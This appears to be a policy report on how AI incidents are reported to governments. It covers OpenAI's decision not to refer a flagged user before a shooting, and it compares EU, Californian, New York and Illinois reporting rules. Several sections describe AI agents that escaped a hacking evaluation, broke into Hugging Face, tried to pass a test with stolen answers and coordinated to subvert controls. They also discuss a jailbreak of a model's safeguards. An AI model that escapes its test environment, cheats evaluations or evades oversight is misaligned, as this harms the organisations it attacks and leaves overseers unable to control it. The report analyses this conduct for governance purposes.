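In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI had flagged conversations about gun violence on the attacker's ChatGPT account and passed them to human reviewers. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and managers decided not to. The Next Web (2026) reports that employees had recommended telling the police and that the company overruled them. OpenAI banned the account.

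OpenAI's reporting threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted police only after the attack. At least 225 days passed between the ban and the shooting, during which OpenAI made no report because an internal check had stopped it.

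The reviewers could read the conversations, so they did not need to verify what the user had written. They had to predict what the user would do, with little evidence beyond the text. Police could have looked for firearms licences, earlier complaints or worried relatives, but they might still have found no grounds to act. It is therefore uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

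The ban also made the attacker harder to monitor. The attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released the attacker's name.

### The privacy case for a high threshold

OpenAI defends caution partly on the grounds that hundreds of millions of people use its products and nearly all of them are harmless. People write violent fiction, describe frightening thoughts or exaggerate when they are angry. Some may stop seeking help if they expect the police to read what they write.

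Suppose reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts a year, of which ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict threshold, reviewers refer 100 accounts to police, including three of the ten. Under a looser one, they refer 2,000, including eight of the ten. The looser threshold identifies five more attackers but also gives police the private conversations of another 1,895 people who would not have attacked anyone.

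Most of the harm from these false alarms falls on users, who may face a police visit or a record that remains after officers decide there was no threat. A company can withdraw a mistaken notice about its own software with little harm to anyone else, but withdrawing a report about a user doesn't restore the user's privacy once police have read the conversation. A mistaken first notice to police therefore does more harm than one to a regulator, unless officers begin with a discreet check of their own records.

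These are good reasons not to forward every flagged conversation, but they are weaker for an account that human reviewers had examined, the company had banned and staff had disagreed about. Accounts in that small group are probably far more likely to be dangerous than those an automated system flags. Requiring the danger to be imminent also excludes people who are planning an attack but haven't told a chatbot when it will happen.

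OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. According to O'Leary, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting* (Shankar, 2026) reports that the company also promised a direct contact point with Canadian police. A contact point would speed up a referral once OpenAI had decided to make one, but it would not have helped in June 2025.

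O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to police if it discovered it today. In her letter, dated 26 February, she said OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months" earlier, and so before the attack. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that the old criteria had excluded. If OpenAI had re-examined the borderline cases when it changed the criteria, police might have received the report in time to act on it.

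## What AI reporting laws require, and when their clocks start

California's law requiring frontier developers to report their most serious incidents had been in effect for more than six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It probably did not cover the break-in because of how it defines a reportable incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition, but the EU uses a different one. The table compares the main rules.

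| Rules | Trigger | Clock start | Deadline | Recipient | Follow-up | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Awareness of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or EU AI Office | Complete report, if the first was incomplete | AI Office informs one national authority |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a highly capable general-purpose model | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Other countries, under confidentiality agreements |
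| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Optional | Governor, legislature, federal government, state agencies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Optional | Other government bodies |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Optional | Governor, legislature, federal government, state agencies |

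If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the states also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Which state laws are in force

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York lawmakers replaced the version the governor signed in December 2025, and the current text is in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026).

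The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties beginning in 2028. Incident reporting probably starts on the earlier date, because the bill the state senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) postponed safety frameworks and audits to 2028 but not incident reporting. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law kept the 72-hour limit.

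All three laws apply only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but do not require it, however dangerous the model.

In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. A developer that expected to lose more than the fine in business if it reported an incident would have little financial reason to report it.

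Few other countries have binding rules for companies that build general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law across twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Reporting duties in these places mostly come from older rules and apply to companies that use AI. China requires providers to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, notes that these rules do not directly address catastrophic risks.

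### What the EU postponed

EU law distinguishes an AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, from the general-purpose model it may run on. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident if the system directly or indirectly led to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers have two days to report an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else.

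*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, September 2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In June 2026, EU lawmakers approved postponing many rules on high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

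The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones three sections of another chapter but not Article 73 itself, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains the test for whether a system is high-risk. Until that section applies, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect.

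Many systems may stay outside the duty even after the new dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems on the market by 2 December 2027 must meet the high-risk requirements only if their providers substantially modify them later. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and not have to report incidents involving it unless it substantially changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

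The amendment also changed who receives some reports. Providers ordinarily report to the country where the incident happened. But a provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, which must then "promptly" inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer's representative is in Ireland and the developer's system harms someone in Poland, the new provision requires the AI Office to tell the Irish authority. It doesn't require the AI Office to tell the Polish authority, which is more likely to be able to help.

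The postponement did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier developers. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it accept the specific deadlines in the table.

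Signatories must provide a timeline, a description of the harm and the model's part in it, and a root cause analysis. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give outsiders a way to report them. Both measures could help companies recognise incidents sooner. In a review that cites material up to October 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

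### What a company must establish before it reports

A reporting trigger can require a company to verify an incident even if the law never mentions verification. Under Article 73, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. Establishing a reasonable likelihood takes less than proof, but it still requires investigation. For example, if a hospital's AI system gives an emergency patient low priority and the patient dies, the provider may need medical records to judge whether faster treatment would have helped.

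Article 73 limits how long this work can delay a report. The 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the first report can be incomplete. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link to the AI system. Requiring less evidence when the harm is worse is consistent with the rule for a single report. A provider could still delay reporting by arguing that it was not aware of a serious incident until it knew about the link, because a serious incident is by definition one that the AI system led to.

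American state laws require a company to establish different things. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
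- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, under two further conditions.

A catastrophic risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The hospital death would not be reportable in California, because nobody had lost control of the system and only one person had died. A model that deceived its developer without harming anyone could be reportable in California but not under Article 73. Schwab and colleagues cite a finding by Gomez and colleagues that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires companies to report near misses or lets officials combine related incidents that are individually too small to report.

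The rule for when the clock starts can add to the verification a developer does before reporting. Under SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident. A company could argue that it has discovered one only when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. New York and Illinois make this harder by starting the clock when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. Postponing a meeting can keep the clock from starting under the FDA's rules for drug trials, but it would not do so in these two states. The developer still needs evidence for every part of the definition before the clock starts.

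The attack on the water utility in the invented case would probably not meet that definition. A customer was directing the model, so nobody had lost control of it, and there was no sign that it had deceived its developer. Even if the attack counted as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, the harm would have to be catastrophic. The 24-hour rule would not help, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already happened. The company could therefore have had no duty under these laws to warn anyone, even if the engineer expected the utility's water to become unsafe the next day.

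### The Hugging Face breach under California's definition

The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so it could be a critical safety incident only under the deception category. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the breach might meet any one of the conditions, but that it was far less clear that it met all of them.

| Condition | For | Against |
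|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, without trying to hide it |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking skill in a closed environment, not deception or attacks on real companies | The models were undergoing an evaluation |
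| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a real cyberattack by themselves | Nobody was hurt, financial losses were limited, and most improvements in AI also increase the harm it could do |

The agents' use of a message board, which OpenAI described in August, makes it easier to argue that they subverted controls. It is weaker evidence of deception, because agents can coordinate without permission and without hiding it.

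The second condition excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text.

The third condition is the hardest to meet because it requires evidence about future disasters, which a company may be unable to judge a few days after an incident. Officials might need details from the report to judge this themselves.

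Requiring all three conditions also makes it easy to justify not reporting. If a lawyer thought each condition had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance that the breach met all three would be only 34%. The lawyer could advise against reporting even though each condition, taken separately, was probably met. The California official who told legislators that the breach fell below the threshold was therefore taking a defensible view of the law, but a court could have disagreed.

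KQED also cites an OpenAI spokesperson, who told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. A company that reports voluntarily chooses when to report and what to include.

### Why legislators accepted a narrow trigger

California's trigger is narrow largely because of political compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, then signed SB 53 the following year after legislators softened it in response to industry objections. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill that would be meaningful "and that he would sign". He still considers SB 53 a strong law, though he expects to do more as AI changes.

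New York's legislators wrote in their findings that timely reports would inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and help the government notice when advanced capabilities appear. Their definition of an incident serves that purpose poorly, because a company that has to report only after an injury, or after deception that meets every condition, may leave many early signs of those capabilities unreported.

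A narrow trigger protects agencies from receiving many uninformative reports, as the FDA does from drug trials. But the states ask for so little information that they could accept many more reports. Their forms require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena suggest a broader trigger for these brief reports and a narrower one for more demanding disclosures. They would include stolen models and loss of control even when nobody was harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures.

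"Unexpected" is vague, and companies would interpret it differently, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to refine the categories. For example, an agency could require a report whenever a model under test reaches the internet without permission. An engineer could establish that from network logs without judging the model's intentions or its effect on catastrophic risk.

Such a rule would also cover near misses. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten of its own evaluation runs. If frontier developers' tests produce such actions at a similar rate, a broad trigger could generate many reports. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine and anonymise some reports and send others at regular intervals. This would be reasonable for familiar failures, but not for an agent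 still attacking another company.

### After a report reaches California

Developers file reports through an online portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The link is on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's page, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so the centre's staff probably read the reports first. The law requires Cal OES to review reports from developers and allows it to review reports from the public. The law does not name a duty officer or set a time limit for reading either.

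An official reading the form would usually need to ask questions, because it does not have to cover the cause, the victims or whether the danger has passed. New York and Illinois have made asking easier by requiring large developers to register three contacts who can answer them. At a weekend, this would help only if someone answers the telephone, which the laws do not require.

Cal OES and the state's attorney general may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but are not required to. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. These risks are good reasons to protect a report's contents, but an official worried about making a mistake could also treat them as reasons not to share it. In the invented case, the governor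 learned of the attack 23 hours after the agency received the report, whereas a California agency could take weeks and still comply with SB 53.

The law does not name other states among the possible recipients. New York's law is broader and lets its office share reports with "other governmental entities" after considering factors such as the incident's severity and any continuing risk. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also receive reports directly from developers. If all three clocks started together, those two states could learn of an incident 12 days before California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters.

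Arnold and Llerena argue that a report has little value if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. They expect the federal government to lead on loss of control and threats to national security, since states often lack the staff and expertise. They also criticise limits on sharing the assessments companies make of the risks from using their own models internally. The California and Illinois laws explicitly let officials pass on incident reports but do not mention these assessments, while New York's law covers both. Long before a reportable incident occurs, an assessment might describe a model that keeps trying to deceive its developer.

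The public will learn much less, because all three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only annual summaries with the companies' names removed. California's first summary is due from January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029.

### The proposal to cut 15 days to 48 hours

In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies technology governance. They proposed shortening California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring companies to report more types of incidents. They also proposed extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, and letting the state shut down dangerous systems if a company refused to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch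 to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The proposal is not yet law, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation but did not mention the deadline in its published comment. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also wants California to toughen the law.

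A 48-hour limit would be feasible for the short report that California already requires. The state could then ask for a second report once the developer knew more. Developers in any of the three states may amend their first report but do not have to, so the government may never learn what caused the incident.

The new deadline would achieve little without the broader trigger. If SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would not have had to report it under either a 48-hour or a 15-day deadline. Even with a broader trigger, the benefit would depend on when the clock started. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day, so if the clock had started on 20 July, neither deadline would have produced an earlier report.

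If the clock instead starts on 27 June, when on-call staff worked out that agents were moving around OpenAI's internal network, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the break-in began. A 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 29 June, 12 days before the break-in. Officials might still have done nothing, but the 48-hour deadline would have given them time to ask why the test was continuing.

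A federal law could eventually replace much of this state reporting. The Trump administration wants national legislation instead of separate state rules, and Wiener, who won election to Congress in November, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. All three state laws already let developers comply by following a state-approved federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send the report to the federal government. California's law doesn't require copies, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from companies that follow the federal rule.

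## Which AI incidents call for speed and which for checking

California gives developers 15 days to report any critical safety incident, unless lives are at immediate risk. But a stolen model needs different handling from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. One way to sort AI incidents is by whether they resemble a missile warning, an air accident or a drug side effect.

| Feature | Missile warning | Air accident | Drug side effect |
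|---|---|---|---|
| How fast harm spreads | Within minutes | At once for those aboard; later if other aircraft have the same fault | Over months or years |
| Whether officials can undo the response | Bomber crews can stand down, but a launch is final | Grounded aircraft can fly again | A drug can return to sale |
| Who holds the evidence | The government, from its own sensors | Investigators, once they reach the wreckage | Doctors, patients and manufacturers, with a few cases each |
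| Cost of a false alarm | Possibly a nuclear war | An unnecessary investigation or grounding | Patients give up a medicine they need |
| Reports needed to see a pattern | One, if a second sensor agrees | One | Usually several |

Under the report-now rule, speed matters more when harm spreads fast, and checking matters more when the response can't be reversed or a false alarm would be harmful. Who should do the checking depends on where the evidence is and how many reports it takes to see a pattern.

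The next table applies these features to four AI incidents. Its entries are reasoned but untested judgements. The deadlines run from when a person at the company thinks the event is probably real.

| Incident | First recipient | Deadline for first notice | Minimum facts | Check that should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | National police unit for cybercrime | 4 hours | Which model; where the data went; whether the thief still has access | Compare the developer's logs with the cloud provider's |
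| Agent outside its test environment | Any organisation it reached, then the regulator | 1 hour to the organisation, 24 hours to the regulator | Times, internet addresses and accounts; whether the agent is still running | Match both organisations' logs; later, ask outsiders to reproduce the behaviour |
| Suspected help with a biological weapon | National police unit for weapons of mass destruction | 24 hours, or immediately if the user seems to have materials | Who holds the account; an outline of the help; any sign of materials or a target | Experts assess the help; police make discreet inquiries |
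| Slow pattern of harmful advice | A registry that covers all developers | 15 days for a death or serious injury, otherwise quarterly | Model version; advice; outcome; number of similar conversations | Compare the rate of harm with the rate expected anyway |

### Stolen weights

A developer that catches someone copying its weights has to cut the connection itself, because no agency could act in time. A one-terabyte file, for example, takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. Police can help once a copy is out, since they may be able to seize the server that received it before the thief moves the file again.

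Once a model has been stolen, the developer cannot switch it off. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model running on someone's own machine leaves no shared records to monitor, and that further training can remove its built-in safeguards. Most of the harm from delay therefore occurs in the first hours, and a 15-day reporting limit would be almost useless. A false alarm, such as an employee's authorised backup mistaken for theft, would waste only a little police time.

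The duty to report should also cover stolen encrypted files. Wei and Heim exclude attacks on AI systems from their study, but they cite a finding about stolen customer data. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

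### An agent outside its test environment

An organisation that an agent has broken into can start changing its passwords within minutes, so it should hear about the break-in before any government does. The developer can pause the test while it investigates, which does little harm if the alarm was false. Neither step requires knowing why the agent behaved as it did.

Once the agent has stopped, the incident looks more like an air accident, in which a single event can justify a full investigation. Ansari draws on aviation to argue that the investigators should be independent of both the operator and the regulator, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. Ortega's 24-hour rule would miss many of these incidents because it covers only models that a developer has released to the public.

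Most escapes will probably harm nobody. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. At that ratio, a developer with three harmful incidents a year would have 900 near misses, or two or three a day. A monthly list would be enough for those, as long as it showed which boundary the agent crossed each time.

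### Suspected help with a biological weapon

Making a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months, so a few hours' delay matters less than it does when model weights are stolen. But a contagious disease could be impossible to contain once it had spread. The developer can see only the conversation, and many people who ask about dangerous pathogens are students, vaccine researchers or novelists.

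Suppose the company's expert reviewers have read the flagged conversations, and one in 100 of those they still find worrying comes from someone trying to make a weapon. If further checking would take a day, the company should report immediately under the report-now rule when a day's delay in a real case would do more than 99 times the harm of a false alarm. A difference that large is plausible if the police only look at purchases and laboratory affiliations, but much less so if they raid the user's home. The company should therefore notify officers who can begin with discreet inquiries.

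Bank reports of suspicious transfers may be a better model for this than missile warnings. According to Ansari, banks monitor their own customers and report suspicions, and officials adjust the reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in law. AI companies could start with a fairly low threshold, and officials could raise it if almost every reported incident proved harmless.

Ortega suggests that if a model helped someone create a biological weapon, the government could speed up vaccine production, order social distancing or use emergency powers. Those measures disrupt millions of lives, so officials should normally wait for evidence that a pathogen exists, such as a laboratory sample or a cluster of unusual illness. The first notice should only outline the model's help, since a full transcript might teach a reader how to make the weapon. Experts could read the transcript at the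 company's offices.

### A slow pattern of harmful advice

If a chatbot sometimes tells people to stop taking a medicine, any one patient's illness may be a coincidence, as with a suspected drug side effect. The company could correct the advice quickly once it knew of the problem, but the evidence is scattered. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. For AI, the equivalent of the retailer is often a company that runs an app on another developer's model. Unless that company passes complaints on, neither the developer nor the registry will see most of them.

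The registry also needs data on how much the model is used, because a rise in reports may not mean the problem is getting worse. If reports of harmful answers rise from 40 in one quarter to 60 in the next, while relevant conversations double from 10 million to 20 million, the rate falls from four reports per million conversations to three.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how far press reports can substitute for official data by comparing a database of driverless-car incidents, built largely from news stories, with the crash reports that companies must send to California within ten days. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12). The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the number per mile seemed to fall, although that fall could have been due to chance.

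Usage figures can also help officials spot a problem sooner. When Abraham and colleagues adjusted reports about deepfakes for publicity and for the spread of deepfake tools, the increase appeared in March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged. They estimated the tools' use crudely, from how many users of a code-sharing site had bookmarked them. Developers could supply much better figures.

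### Grading deadlines by severity

Abraham and colleagues also suggest that governments set deadlines by severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the least severe. They argue that statistical tracking works best with prompt reports. They make the suggestion in a single sentence and do not test it.

Wei and Heim's case studies of reporting in nine American industries support the general idea. The industries are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Compulsory reporting in these industries generally covers serious harm, while reporting of near misses tends to be voluntary. Wei and Heim suggest staged reporting for severe AI incidents, but they did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, so their study cannot show whether 24 hours is better than three days.

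They also warn that companies exploit vague definitions. When the American road safety regulator was unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same defect.

Severity is especially tempting to dispute because often nobody knows it when the reporting period begins. Under graded deadlines, the company in the invented case could have treated the attack as minor on Saturday morning and given itself 15 days to report it.

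A safer rule would apply the shortest deadline until the company can show that an incident is minor. Suppose a company has 100 incidents of unknown severity in a year and ten prove to be severe. If it treats them all as minor, the government may hear about those ten as much as 14 days late. If it treats them all as severe, it sends 90 notices earlier than necessary, which at half an hour each is 45 hours of work done sooner than it had to be. Deadlines based on the kind of event, as in the table of AI incidents, would avoid much of the guesswork about severity, because an engineer can usually tell that an agent has reached the internet before anyone knows what harm it did.

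### Where the comparisons break

After a plane crash, federal investigators travel to the site and have full access to flight logs and maintenance records. By contrast, an AI developer usually holds the main evidence about its own failure, and its reputation and income may depend on what that evidence shows. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a tamper-evident record that can help establish when a company detected an incident and what it knew at each stage of reporting. Such a record makes later changes visible, but it can't prove that the company recorded everything.

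Cloud providers sometimes keep a second copy of prompts and responses. According to Ansari, Google's Vertex AI platform keeps them for 60 days for certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable, regardless of the developer's own policy. This would help to verify a break-in noticed within a week, but would be much less useful for a pattern that emerges slowly. In the driverless-car data that Abraham and colleagues used, reports appeared on average 170 days after the incident, well beyond a 60-day limit.

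One model also runs in many places at once. A failure that affects one conversation in a million would occur 100 times a day in a model that handles 100 million conversations daily. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether harm that one model causes across many deployments counts as one incident or many. The answer can decide whether the harm is large enough to report. Repairs are also uncertain. Wei and Heim note that engineers can patch security flaws, but unsafe answers are probabilistic and harder to eliminate.

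The comparisons also assume that whoever receives a report can assess it. NORAD's officers understood their own radars, but few agencies have staff who can judge whether a model helped with a weapon, and Ortega doesn't settle how an agency would acquire that ability. Many governments also have no rule under which they would receive a report. Schwab and colleagues compiled 105 records on serious incidents for twenty jurisdictions, and 78 of them confirm that a rule is absent. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI but only two on incident reporting. Governments could share a small group of technical experts, though those experts would need to be reachable by telephone at weekends.

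### Objections to early notice

A report about a weakness can help attackers if it leaks. Companies could limit the first notice to what the recipient needs to act, and hold back technical details until they have fixed the flaw. But if other developers' models share the weakness, withholding details could leave those developers without a warning they need, so the agency should be able to send them a short description of the problem.

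Fear of liability also discourages reports. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits. Abraham and colleagues propose legal protection, or credit for good faith, for companies that disclose near misses. But complete immunity could remove a useful deterrent. Wei and Heim also cite a study in which mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. Protecting only the notice itself would preserve some of that effect.

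Reporting distracts staff most from containing an incident when they must notify many agencies. For cyber incidents, 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements. A company that had to make ten half-hour calls would spend five hours on them. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model because it takes a single report of an incident, such as a chemical spill or a railway accident, and forwards it to the right agencies.

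Governments may also act harshly on a notice that turns out to be wrong or exaggerated. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model and told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

The next day, the government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It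 had reviewed a demonstration that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too.

CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of joint analysis. Lifting them does not prove that the original warning was wrong, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down. But officials did much of their checking after acting, and customers lost access for more than two weeks. Other developers may now hesitate to report a weakness in their own models.

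The episode also produced a new promise to report. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to inform the government of "any malicious activity". If officials read that literally, a company with hundreds of millions of users could send them far more reports than they can check.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a fair and transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. Under such a process, an order based on a first notice could require written reasons and expire after, say, 72 hours. Officials could use that time to have independent evaluators try the same technique on rival models, which would have tested Anthropic's main defence. They could renew the order if the danger proved real or the tests needed longer, but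 would have to explain why.
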